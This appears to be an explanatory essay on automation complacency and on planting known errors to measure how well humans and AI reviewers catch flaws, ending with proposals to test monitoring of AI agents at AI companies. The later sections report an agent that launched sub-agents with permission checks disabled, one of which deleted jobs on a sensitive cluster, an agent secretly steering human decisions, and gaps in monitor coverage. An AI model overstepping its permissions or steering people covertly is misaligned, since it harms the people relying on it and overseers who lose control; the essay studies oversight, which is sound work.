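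The first experimental evidence of complacency's effect on performance came from a flight simulator. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constantly high or constantly low for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

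After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of later studies, also found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

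The 1993 experiment mainly compared constant with variable reliability, though it is often taken to show that people monitor reliable machines badly. It suggests that people neglect a system whose performance never changes, provided they have other work to do, as a doctor answering messages between appointments does. If the result carries over, putting many planted errors in an occasional batch of drafts might hold a doctor's attention better than spreading the same number evenly. Becker and colleagues' students did about equally well with either arrangement, but they had no other work besides searching for letters.

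Biro and colleagues did not vary the error rate, so we can only conjecture that their doctors were complacent. The doctors also saw only eighteen drafts, which gave them little time to learn how reliable the tool was. Any trust they had in it may have formed before the study.

### Following advice that is often wrong

If expecting few errors were the whole problem, people should resist an AI system that errs often. Several experiments show that they don't.

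In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received unaltered advice, and the others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average diagnostic scores of 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, and an estimated loss of 14 percentage points after adjustment. That loss is averaged over all six cases, so if scores fell only in the three cases with errors, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

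An earlier mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues first gave people reason to trust the system. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

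| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

At a 30% error rate, even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these cases right. The experiment does not show what would have happened without the ten correct suggestions at the start, because everyone saw them.

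Warning people that a system is unreliable may not be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice despite such a warning. Similarly, when Kosovicheva and colleagues warned drivers about rare hazards, the warning did not prevent the drivers from missing them.

Some reviewers see the correct answer and still follow the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists on breast scans with misleading AI estimates of cancer risk. The trainees first put each scan into a standard category of suspicion and then decided how to manage the patient. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they changed the patient's management to fit the AI's wrong estimate. Looking harder at these scans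 would not have helped, because the trainees had already read them correctly.

Deference is sometimes the right choice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 experiment with X-rays, correct AI feedback raised people's accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8. On those figures, feedback improves overall accuracy if it is right more than about 26% of the time. For the students in the study, who lost 9.6 points to incorrect feedback, the threshold is about 42%. A reviewer who defers to a highly reliable system will usually be right, so the habit is hard to break, and breaking it entirely would do harm.

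People adjust to errors they see. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) asked people to bid to use an AI tool after it had made one, three or five errors. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. Planted errors could lower trust in the same way, which is useful when reviewers trust a tool too much. But if the tool rarely errs by itself and most of the mistakes people see are planted, they may trust it less than it deserves and stop using it.

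Doctors may already trust message drafts less in practice than they did in the simulation. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found from the logs of a large New York City health system that 75 health professionals used only 19.4% of AI drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. Many of the unused drafts were never needed, because the software drafted answers to every message, including the 80% that received no reply. Unused drafts can't harm patients, but the logs don't show whether the flawed drafts were among them.

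### Reviewers who do better

Experience protects some reviewers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weak, bulging blood vessels in brain scans, with and without AI markings. When the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% when they read the same scans without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each group contributed only 30 readings, so the experienced readers' identical results may be partly luck. In the mammogram experiment, by contrast, experience reduced the damage but did not prevent it. One possible reason for the difference is that a false marking directs the reader to a particular spot, which an expert can examine and dismiss.

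Professionals also resisted bad advice fairly well in a dermatology task, largely because they resisted advice in general. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compared people's answers before and after misleading AI advice. Accuracy fell from 51% to 44% among the dermatology participants, and from 51% to 34% among non-experts in a task about art. The dermatology participants kept a correct first answer 85% of the time when the AI gave a different one, but they switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one only 10% of the time.

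In the art task, participants received misleading advice in five trials and correct advice in 19. Those who did best on the five misleading trials tended to do worse on the other 19. This pattern resembles a shift in criterion, meaning a greater readiness to reject advice whether or not it is correct. A manager who scored reviewers only on planted errors would have ranked the participants who most resisted advice highest.

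*EduPanel* (2026) also measured false alarms. Experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, which implies a sensitivity of about d′ = 1.1. With a neutral criterion, they would have missed about 29% of the errors instead of 56%, but also objected to about 29% of the correct ratings. Their misses therefore came partly from reluctance to object, which planted errors might change, and partly from difficulty telling good ratings from bad.

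The experts also caught larger errors more often. They caught 29% of planted errors that moved a rating by two points, 41% of those that moved it by three and 55% of those that moved it by four. An organisation that planted only large errors would overestimate how well its reviewers catch small ones.

Another experiment in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* lowered the quality of an AI system's advice partway through a task in which people chose moves. Their performance dropped sharply and then partly recovered, so people can adapt to a change in reliability during a task, though they make serious mistakes first.

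### Attention, time, knowledge and documents

Planted errors can encourage a doctor to read AI-drafted replies carefully, but they don't give the doctor more time, up-to-date knowledge or the document needed to check a claim.

Doctors may not have time to check every draft carefully. In Biro and Ratwani's scribe simulation, doctors needed almost four and a half minutes to correct each note. If a careful check of a message draft took that long, 50 drafts would take nearly four hours a day. Doctors already spend more than half their day on messages and documentation, and one with only an hour for the inbox would have to skim most of the drafts, however many contained planted errors. Bad drafts can add to the load. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of this problem in 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Even with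 more time, doctors can miss errors. In the Pakistani trial, flawed advice misled participants who had 75 minutes for six cases, or more than 12 minutes each, and could consult other resources.

Missing knowledge can look like carelessness. A doctor who hasn't seen the latest vaccination guidance will approve outdated advice even after reading every word of it. If that error was planted, telling the doctor about it afterwards teaches one useful fact about vaccines but does little for the next gap in the doctor's knowledge. A doctor who looks closely at the misspelled drug name, however, should recognise the error. At least 65% of the doctors missed it too, so ignorance cannot explain all the misses.

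Missing documents matter more for scribe notes than for the four message drafts. The ketoacidosis draft answered a message that described textbook signs, so the doctor already had the main evidence. Two of the scribes that Fox and colleagues examined reported physical examinations in their notes on telephone calls, an error that a doctor who had been on the call could have spotted from memory. But a doctor may not remember every allergy or dose that a patient mentioned, and would then need a transcript to notice that one was missing from the note.

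Even a note written by another clinician may be a poor substitute for the transcript. Fox and colleagues used AI models to compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered. The notes averaged 10.7 such differences in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

To help separate these causes, researchers could show the patient's message alone to doctors who missed the blood-clot error and ask them how soon the patient needs care. Doctors who answer correctly have the knowledge to catch the error, so they either overlooked it or deferred to the draft. Those who answer wrongly need training or a colleague's help. Researchers could test the other explanations by giving half of the doctors twice as long or by attaching the relevant record to half of the drafts.

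Biro and Ratwani propose that software highlight critical passages, such as the names of medications, for doctors to verify. Highlighting saves time and directs attention to the typing error, but it would not have revealed the missing warning about ketoacidosis, because the draft had no such passage to highlight. To catch omissions, the software could list the symptoms in the patient's message and make the doctor confirm that the reply addresses each one.

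## AI reviewers told how often the drafter errs

The doctors in the simulation had to guess how often the drafts were wrong. A researcher can tell an AI reviewer the error rate, vary it and log every check the reviewer makes. Lijo ran such an experiment for *Counting the Bandages*, after working out how long a reviewer should check.

### How long to check

In Lijo's full model, the reviewer chooses how many minutes to spend on each draft. If a draft contains an error, V minutes of checking find it with probability

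1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error. With κ = 5 minutes, the chance is 63% after five minutes, 86% after ten and 95% after 15. The formula comes from a 1946 US Navy report on search, and it suits a searcher who never gets a better idea of where to look.

Suppose a share q of drafts contain an error, fixing an error takes R minutes, and an escaped error costs c minutes. After V minutes of checking, the chance that a draft still has an undetected error is q·e^(−V/κ). One more minute finds about 1/κ of these errors and saves c − R minutes for each. The reviewer should continue until an extra minute saves only a minute, which happens when

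q·e^(−V/κ) = κ/(c − R).

The left side is the share of drafts that go out with an error. The right side, which Lijo calls q†, doesn't depend on how good the drafter is. In Lijo's example, κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. Solving for V gives the best checking time, κ ln(q/q†), or zero if q is below q†.

| Drafts with an error | Checking time per draft | Errors missed | Drafts sent out with an error |
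|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 4% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 0.85% |
| 0.85% | none | 100% | 0.85% |
| 0.2% | none | 100% | 0.2% |

A better drafter therefore saves time without reducing escaped errors, until its error rate drops below 0.85%. Below that rate nobody checks the drafts, so any further drop in the error rate means fewer errors reach the customer. The share of errors missed rises tenfold between the first two rows. This resembles the low-prevalence effect, but the reviewer's attention is perfect throughout, and it misses more errors because it spends less time on each draft, which is the right response to a better drafter.

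An organisation can reduce escaped errors while the reviewer is still checking only by lowering q†. It could do this by making errors quicker to find, for instance by attaching a source to each figure. Halving κ halves the share of drafts that go out with an error.

In the model, planting errors can be worthwhile when an escaped error harms the organisation much more than the reviewer. Suppose an escaped error loses the organisation 6,000 minutes, of which the reviewer bears only 600. If 0.5% of drafts contain a real error, the organisation would want the reviewer to check each draft for about nine minutes, but the reviewer does no checking. Suppose the organisation then plants errors in another 4.5% of drafts and makes the reviewer bear 600 minutes for missing one. With errors in 5% of drafts, the reviewer's best choice is to check each draft for about nine minutes. This finds 83% of the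 errors, including the real ones, if both kinds are equally hard to find. But if an escaped error loses the organisation only 600 minutes, planting errors is a mistake, because the reviewer would spend nine minutes on each draft to save the organisation about two and a half.

A reviewer can also be wrong about the error rate. One who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are spends about 12 minutes less on each draft, as long as the true rate is above 8.5%. Once someone has dealt with the extra escaped errors, the organisation has lost 33.5 minutes per draft. If the reviewer instead believes errors are ten times more common than they are, the organisation loses only about seven minutes.

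Some of these results depend on the search formula and on the reviewer using the full time regardless of what it finds. If the reviewer stops at the first error it finds, slightly more drafts go out with an error when the drafter is better (0.84% when the drafter errs 2% of the time, compared with 0.60% when it errs 30% of the time). However, trusting the drafter too much never makes the reviewer check more or let fewer errors through, whatever the shape of the search formula.

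Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, use a similar model in which the worker can also do the task by hand. A slight difference in how well two workers check can then change their best choice, so that one does the task and the other delegates it to the AI system. A more accurate AI system can leave an employer worse off with some workers, because it leads them to delegate when the employer would prefer that they did the task themselves.

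### Showing that a drafter needs no review

Below q† checking doesn't pay, but someone first has to show that the drafter is that good. If the true error rate is q, the chance that k randomly chosen drafts are all correct is (1 − q)^k. To rule out a rate of q† or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when q = q†. Solving for k gives

k ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − q†), or about 3/q†.

For a threshold of 0.85%, that is 352 drafts without a single error, or about four weeks' work for someone who checks 18 a day. One error among them raises the number to about 560. If an escaped error leads to 6,000 minutes of lost time instead of 600, the threshold falls to 0.083% and the number rises to about 3,600.

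These numbers assume that the auditor finds every error. An auditor who has stopped looking will also report 352 clean drafts in a row. If the auditor finds only 70% of planted errors, and real errors are equally hard to find, the organisation needs about 500 clean audits instead of 352.

### A reviewer that did the arithmetic

Lijo's reviewer was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each brief gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies for the quarter that ended in June 2026. The companies filed their accounts too late for the model to have seen them in training. A draft was either correct or had one wrong figure, such as last year's figure, another company's figure or one with two digits swapped.

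The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. The prompt set the time lost at 3 minutes per lookup and 600 minutes per escaped error. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and broke even at an error rate of 4.5%.

When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. In the next test, the reviewer learned the drafter's true error rate and chose how much to check:

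| Stated error rate | Average loss without checking | Cost of a full check | What the reviewer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 minutes | 27 minutes | Checked nothing in three reviews out of four |
| 5% | 30 minutes | 27 minutes | Checked every line in 54% of reviews |
| 10% or more | 60 minutes or more | 27 minutes | Checked every line in all reviews |

The reviewer's explanations match this table. In all 20 reviews at 2% with at most one lookup, the reviewer compared the two costs in writing.

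The reviewer used either no lookups or all nine in 96% of the 120 reviews, contrary to what the model of gradual checking predicts. This was a small mistake, because at a 5% error rate a single lookup takes 3 minutes and leaves an average loss of about 20, which is better than checking everything or nothing. The reviewer seems to have compared only those two extremes.

### Told 3% when the truth was 30%

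Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts, 30% of which contained an error. When the prompt stated the true error rate, the reviewer checked something in every draft and no wrong figure got through. When the prompt said 3%, the reviewer checked nothing in 29 of the drafts, and wrong figures got through in nine of the 12 faulty ones. Going by the minutes the prompt assigned to lookups and errors, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of lookups per brief and caused 135 minutes of losses per brief.

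The reviewer missed these errors only because it didn't look up the lines that exposed them. Whenever it did look one up, it corrected the wrong figure. People who search for rare targets usually look less and also demand more evidence before they object, but this reviewer looked less without demanding more evidence.

A third version of the prompt kept the 3% figure and told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. Wrong figures remained in 17.5% of the briefs.

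Lijo compares this with *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), in which eight AI models rated 20 texts from 0 to 5. When a text came with a low score, supposedly from an earlier evaluation, seven of the models gave lower ratings on average, by up to 0.7 points. The researchers tested a warning to ignore such information with only one model on one task, where it did not reduce the effect.

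Warnings worked better in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026). Four AI judges checked whether an answer cited an internet technical standard that a newer one had replaced. They saw the titles, dates and summaries of both standards, and in some conditions also a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half the entries from this record, so it wrongly listed some replaced standards as still in force. The results for 24 such standards were as follows:

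| Judge | Caught without the record | Caught with the faulty record | Caught with the faulty record and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The warning, which stated that the record was incomplete and might omit replacements, also brought back false alarms. When GPT-5.5 had the record without the warning, it wrongly objected to none of 48 standards still in force. Adding the warning raised that to eight, the same number as without any record. Shah and colleagues conclude that the judges probably went back to relying on the texts rather than weighing the two kinds of evidence better.

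One likely reason for the difference is that these judges already had the evidence. Lijo's reviewer had to pay for evidence, and the warning didn't give it a different error rate to use in its calculation. A warning that the rate might be as high as 30% could have worked better, though Lijo didn't test one.

Leaving out the drafter's error rate may be simpler. In a separate test, the reviewer received no information about the drafter and checked every line of all 20 drafts. Lijo also cites a study of AI code reviewers by Alexopoulos and others, in which removing misleading descriptions restored detection.

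Prompts can also state the reviewer's duty. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) had eight AI models write court rulings from material in which a lawyer's argument contained a planted error. The error appeared in 2.9% of 3,832 rulings. A prompt that stated the duty to check did not change this rate, but it raised the share of rulings that openly corrected the error from 9% to 25%. In most cases the models left the error out without mentioning it. A silent correction like this would protect the customer of a financial brief, but nobody would learn that the drafter had made a mistake.

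### Obedience to a price

Lijo tested one reviewer model, with the costs written into its prompt. The reviewer skipped checks because the numbers in the prompt implied that it should, not because its attention lapsed. The experiment provides little evidence on whether AI reviewers get worse at spotting errors as errors become rarer, because there were no faulty drafts in the 2% condition and only one in the 5% condition.

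The reviewer also started each brief in a fresh session, so it could not learn from earlier ones. Planted errors change what an airport screener expects, but they would not have changed this reviewer's behaviour unless someone also updated the error rate in its prompt. To get such a reviewer to check every line, an organisation can tell it to do so or raise the stated cost of an escaped error. Planted errors would still help measure whether it does, provided it doesn't recognise them as tests.

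The planted errors may have been easier to catch than natural ones. One kind was a figure copied from another company, which appears twice in the brief. With between one and nine lookups, the reviewer caught 89% of these errors, compared with 44% to 67% of the other kinds. Lijo planned to test this by comparing planted errors with natural ones, but the drafter, the smaller model Claude Haiku 5.5, made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs.

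Those 140 clean briefs imply an error rate below 2.1%, with 95% confidence. This is less than half the break-even rate of 4.5%, so at these stakes the organisation could have stopped reviewing. About 67 clean audits are enough to show that the error rate is below break-even. In the test where the reviewer checked all 20 drafts, it found nothing to correct, and using both models cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone.

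### What AI reviewers miss when they look

Each of Lijo's errors contradicted a particular line in the accounts. Errors in scientific papers are often harder to pin down. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI review systems. The first set of errors proved far too easy, so Litvak made them subtler, partly by deleting information that a careful reader would want. Some of the results were as follows:

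| System | Planted errors caught | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Refine.ink (commercial) | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial) | 30 | 125 |
| All 11 systems pooled | 93 | 3,641 |

Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but combining different models found many. An organisation that wants a second AI reviewer should therefore choose a different model.

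Pooling the systems' comments caught 22 errors that the best system missed, but to benefit from this, someone would have to read about 360 comments per paper, many of them duplicates. Litvak did not measure false alarms, because the papers also had flaws that were not planted and nobody had established which comments were right. A system that commented on every sentence might therefore have caught more planted errors without being useful. Litvak used another AI model to decide whether each comment matched a planted error, and checked only some of the results.

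Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, found much the same with papers from eight fields. Their best system caught 71.6% of planted errors, and combining six models raised this to 83.3%. The best system had GPT-5.5 read one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of definitions and claims. The same model caught 59.8% when asked to review the whole paper in a single request. When the researchers offered the best system to the public, most complaints were about false alarms and trivial comments.

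Litvak and Nguyen's group tested models from the first half of 2026, so newer ones may score higher. But the seven errors that none of Litvak's systems caught were all omissions, and newer models may still miss errors of this kind. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statements about whether the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported everything they measured. No system flagged the missing statements, though without them a reader can't rule out that the researchers reported only the results that worked.

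### Missing information

Language models had trouble with omissions even when they could compare a text with the original. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a poem or a piece of code together with a copy that lacked some lines, and asked which lines were missing. Three models that spotted nearly all inserted lines in poems did far worse with deleted ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because the models work by attending to pieces of text, and a deletion leaves nothing to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved the scores considerably, but a reviewer can't do that without already knowing what is missing.

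Fox and colleagues tested AI judges on clinical notes, giving them the transcript of each consultation. They built 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single planted error. A judge that guessed would score the flawed note lower in half the pairs. Eight versions of a judge scored it lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing.

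Asking the judge to look for omissions mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not they were complete. One version, which checked only accuracy, flagged 9.6% of notes with an omission and 7.4% of complete notes. When also told to look for missing information, it flagged 42.3% and 32.1%. Its criterion for flagging a note became much looser, but its ability to tell incomplete notes from complete ones rose only from about d′ = 0.1 to 0.3. Planting omissions in the notes such a judge reviews, or rewarding it for finding them, would probably not help much more than this instruction did.

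Changing the task improved sensitivity. Fox and colleagues had a model list the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then check the note for each one. They flagged a note if any critical fact was absent, which caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. A single prompt telling the model to make and check such a list caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms, when the model had room to reason at length. Both results imply a sensitivity of about d′ = 1.2. The first method costs 45 cents per note and names the missing fact, while the single prompt costs less than five cents but gives only a score.

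The separate checks matter more than the list. A judge that received the list but still gave one overall score got only about a third of the improvement. More reasoning without the separate checks also helped, but it helped at least as much with added and altered facts as with omissions, so omissions remained the weak point.

Neither method works when a fact missing from its proper section appears elsewhere in the note. For example, a doctor who reads only the allergy section will miss an allergy mentioned only in the treatment plan. The first method flagged none of the 57 notes with this kind of omission.

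### From planted omissions to real ones

Fox and colleagues also ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial AI scribes:

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged: planted | Notes with an omission flagged: real | Other notes flagged: planted set | Other notes flagged: real set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List, then check each fact | 24.6% | 51.7% | 2.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 85.1% | 6.2% | 44.2% |

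A hospital that relied only on the planted omissions would have expected far fewer correct flags and far fewer false alarms than it would get on real notes. Real notes leave out many things at once, while each test note had only one omission. Some of the false alarms may also be correct, because the earlier review that cleared those notes may have missed some omissions. When the researchers adjusted the single prompt's threshold on the real notes, the prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with an omission and flagged 5.2% of the others. Testing with planted errors had therefore led to a method that works on real notes, but the threshold chosen that way was wrong for them.

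The same approach could catch a lawsuit missing from a financial brief. One model would list the important matters in the company's filings without seeing the brief, and another would check whether the brief mentions each one. Lijo's reviewer instead checked the brief's figures against the accounts, so even nine lookups would not have revealed a missing lawsuit.

A reviewer of a scientific paper often has no fuller source for making such a list. It could instead use a standard set of questions, such as whether the authors state that they reported every measure. That question would cover the missing disclosure that all 11 of Litvak's systems overlooked, but only because someone already knows to ask it.

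## Proposals to plant errors in AI agents' work

Companies that develop AI now hand much of their own programming and research to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks such as writing and running code. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) estimates that human safety reviewers see less than 0.01% of what such agents do, both at Anthropic and at OpenAI. The report, written for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, proposes planting flaws in agents' work to find out how many go undetected.

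### How little people review

The OpenAI figure comes from the company's March 2026 report on how it monitors its internal coding agents. Pistillo and colleagues infer from the report that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of the agents' runs were sent for review.

The Anthropic figure combines two of the company's reports. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, reports that AI monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand. Anthropic's August risk report states that people read about 50 transcripts a week. Since the monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, the weekly total must be between 50 million and 100 million, so people read one transcript in every one to two million. The estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

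ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the risk report, describes what happens to the other flags. Software filters out apparent false positives, and researchers read what remains. The monitors don't read everything either. They cover some of the traffic from common agent tools in full, but only 5% or 25% of other kinds and as little as 0.2% of the rest that involves tools. In one case an employee gave an agent an open-ended task outside this monitoring. The agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computer cluster. Staff found out only because the jobs were gone.

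All these percentages refer to safety review, in which someone looks for misbehaviour. Programmers also read agents' code before they use it, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at the company. Planted errors could therefore test both the people who approve agents' work all day and a small team that reads a few dozen flagged transcripts a week.

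### Testing the reviewer or the whole chain

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write about the first group in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that working with AI agents wears down the attention and skill needed to oversee them. An agent asks its user to approve one action after another until the user stops reading closely. If a developer then treats approvals as evidence of good work and trains on them, the model may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve, which weakens oversight further.

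One remedy Mitchell and colleagues propose is to plant canaries, or known errors, in an agent's output. If a user misses canaries, an employer could give them a break, move them to other work or retrain them. Tired people are poor judges of their own tiredness, and this check doesn't depend on their judgement. Mitchell and colleagues do not test the idea or say how many canaries to plant.

Pistillo and colleagues are more concerned with the second group. They propose that testers plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, throughout agents' activity. Companies would report the share of these flaws that neither the AI monitors nor people caught. A US government body would set the standard, and independent assessors would examine the results. Besides airport screening, the proposal has a precedent in clinical laboratories, which must process test samples, whose known results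 are withheld from them, alongside patients' samples or face sanctions.

The same report suggests a version for major decisions, such as whether to deploy a new model. Testers would slip in flawed proposals from AI agents and count how many the decision-makers overrode. In a trial the report cites, 86% of the time people chose the option their AI agent had secret instructions to favour.

A canary in the reviewer's queue and a flaw planted upstream can give very different results. Suppose monitors see 90% of agents' activity and flag 80% of the flaws in it. A filter passes half of those flags on, and people recognise 75% of the flaws they receive. The share of flaws that the whole chain catches is

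0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 27%.

A canary test would show a catch rate of 75% and miss most of the problem. Perfect reviewers would raise the overall catch rate only to 36%, while a filter that passed on every correct flag would raise it to 54%. Planting flaws upstream also takes more work, because testers would have to plant about 111 for 40 to reach a person.

The upstream test is more informative for the small safety team. Its members read transcripts that software has flagged as suspicious, so they may see real problems often enough to stay alert, and the larger risk is in the transcripts they never receive. Canaries are better suited to users who approve every action, because those users see everything and nearly all of it is fine.

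Some gaps in monitoring can be calculated without a test. If a monitor reads 0.2% of a certain kind of traffic, it will miss at least 99.8% of the flaws there. Testers would have to plant 20,000 flaws in that traffic for the monitor to read about 40 of them. They would do better to plant flaws only in the part that the monitor reads, then multiply the detection rate by the coverage.

Planting errors upstream also requires a system that works well enough for them to stand out. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) put errors into documents for an early-stage AI system that carried out an auditing procedure. Over 220 runs, their monitors could not distinguish runs with planted errors from clean ones, because faults in how the system's parts fitted together obscured the difference. Fixed rules sent about 2% of the monitors' findings to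 people. The number of planted errors those people caught would have been a poor measure of how well they reviewed, so the faults needed fixing first.

### How many canaries to plant

In the earlier example of the financial brief reviewer, the AI system gets one brief in 10,000 wrong. If one brief in 100 contains a canary, 10,000 briefs include about 100 canaries and one real error, so 99% of the errors the reviewer sees are planted.

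As in Ann's restaurant, someone has to investigate each reported error that isn't on the list of planted ones, even though such a high share of planted errors makes it tempting to treat every error as a test.

The canary rate also determines how soon there are enough results to mean anything:

| Canaries | Share of errors that are planted | Time to see 40 canaries at 18 briefs a day | Time to see 40 canaries at 300 approvals a day |
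|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 10 years | 6 months |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 1 year | 13 working days |
| 1 in 20 | 99.8% | 9 weeks | 3 working days |

A reviewer who catches 30 of 40 canaries has a detection rate of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 87%. This result shows that the reviewer is checking the work but misses some errors. It isn't precise enough to rank the reviewer below a colleague who caught 34. Narrowing the margin to plus or minus five percentage points takes nearly 290 canaries, or about 29,000 briefs if one in 100 contains a canary, so an employer who wants that precision has to pool the results of many reviewers.

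Anthropic's safety team would face the same difficulty. At 50 transcripts a week, with one canary per 100 transcripts, the team would need 80 weeks to see 40 canaries. Two canaries a week would reduce that to 20 weeks and make up 4% of the team's reading.

Planting an error in one of every 100 items is enough to measure reviewers' attention but does little to raise it, because an ideal observer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 still misses about 90% of errors when they are that rare. Raising reviewers' expectation of errors enough to matter would take a rate closer to one in 20.

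### When a missed canary should trigger a break

Mitchell and colleagues call missed canaries direct evidence of degraded judgement, but a single miss is weak evidence. Suppose a user is tired 20% of the time and catches 75% of canaries when alert but only 40% when tired. After one miss, the chance that the user is tired is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 37.5%.

An employer who called a break after every miss would usually interrupt an alert user. The chance that the user is not alert rises to 59% after two misses in a row and 78% after three, assuming the user's condition stays the same throughout.

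That condition is hard to meet. If one in 100 actions is a canary, someone who approves 300 actions a day sees three canaries a day, so three misses in a row would reveal the tiredness only at about the end of the workday. The reviewer of briefs sees a canary every five or six days. Canaries at these rates could support a decision about retraining, which can wait for months of results, but a decision about a break needs a faster signal.

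Every approval leaves a record, so such signals are available. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether users spend less time on each review while approving as much as before, object less often as the day goes on, or stop asking for further information when the stakes rise. Any of these could have an innocent explanation, such as growing familiarity with the work. An employer could use these signals to decide when to offer a break, and use canaries over a longer period to find out whether reviewers miss more errors when they work quickly.

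The employer also needs to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected every brief would catch every canary. Real errors are so rare that nearly every objection to a brief without a canary is a false alarm, so the employer can estimate the false-alarm rate from ordinary work once someone has checked the objections. A reviewer who catches 75% of canaries and flags 5% of ordinary briefs has a sensitivity of about d′ = 2.3. Another who catches 75% but flags 30% has a sensitivity of about 1.2, and probably needs better information or training more than a rest. The measure that Pistillo and colleagues propose also leaves out false alarms, so a company could improve its score by setting its monitors to flag almost everything. Reporting false alarms alongside misses would discourage that.

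### Estimating the errors that remain

Software engineers have used planted errors for a different purpose since the 1970s, in a method usually credited to Harlan Mills of IBM. They add known bugs to a program, let testers search it, and use the share of planted bugs found to estimate how many real ones remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. The formula is

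estimated real errors = real errors found × (errors planted / planted errors found).

Suppose engineers plant 40 bugs and the testers find 30 of them, along with six real bugs. The estimate is 6 × 40/30 = 8 real bugs, of which two have not been found.

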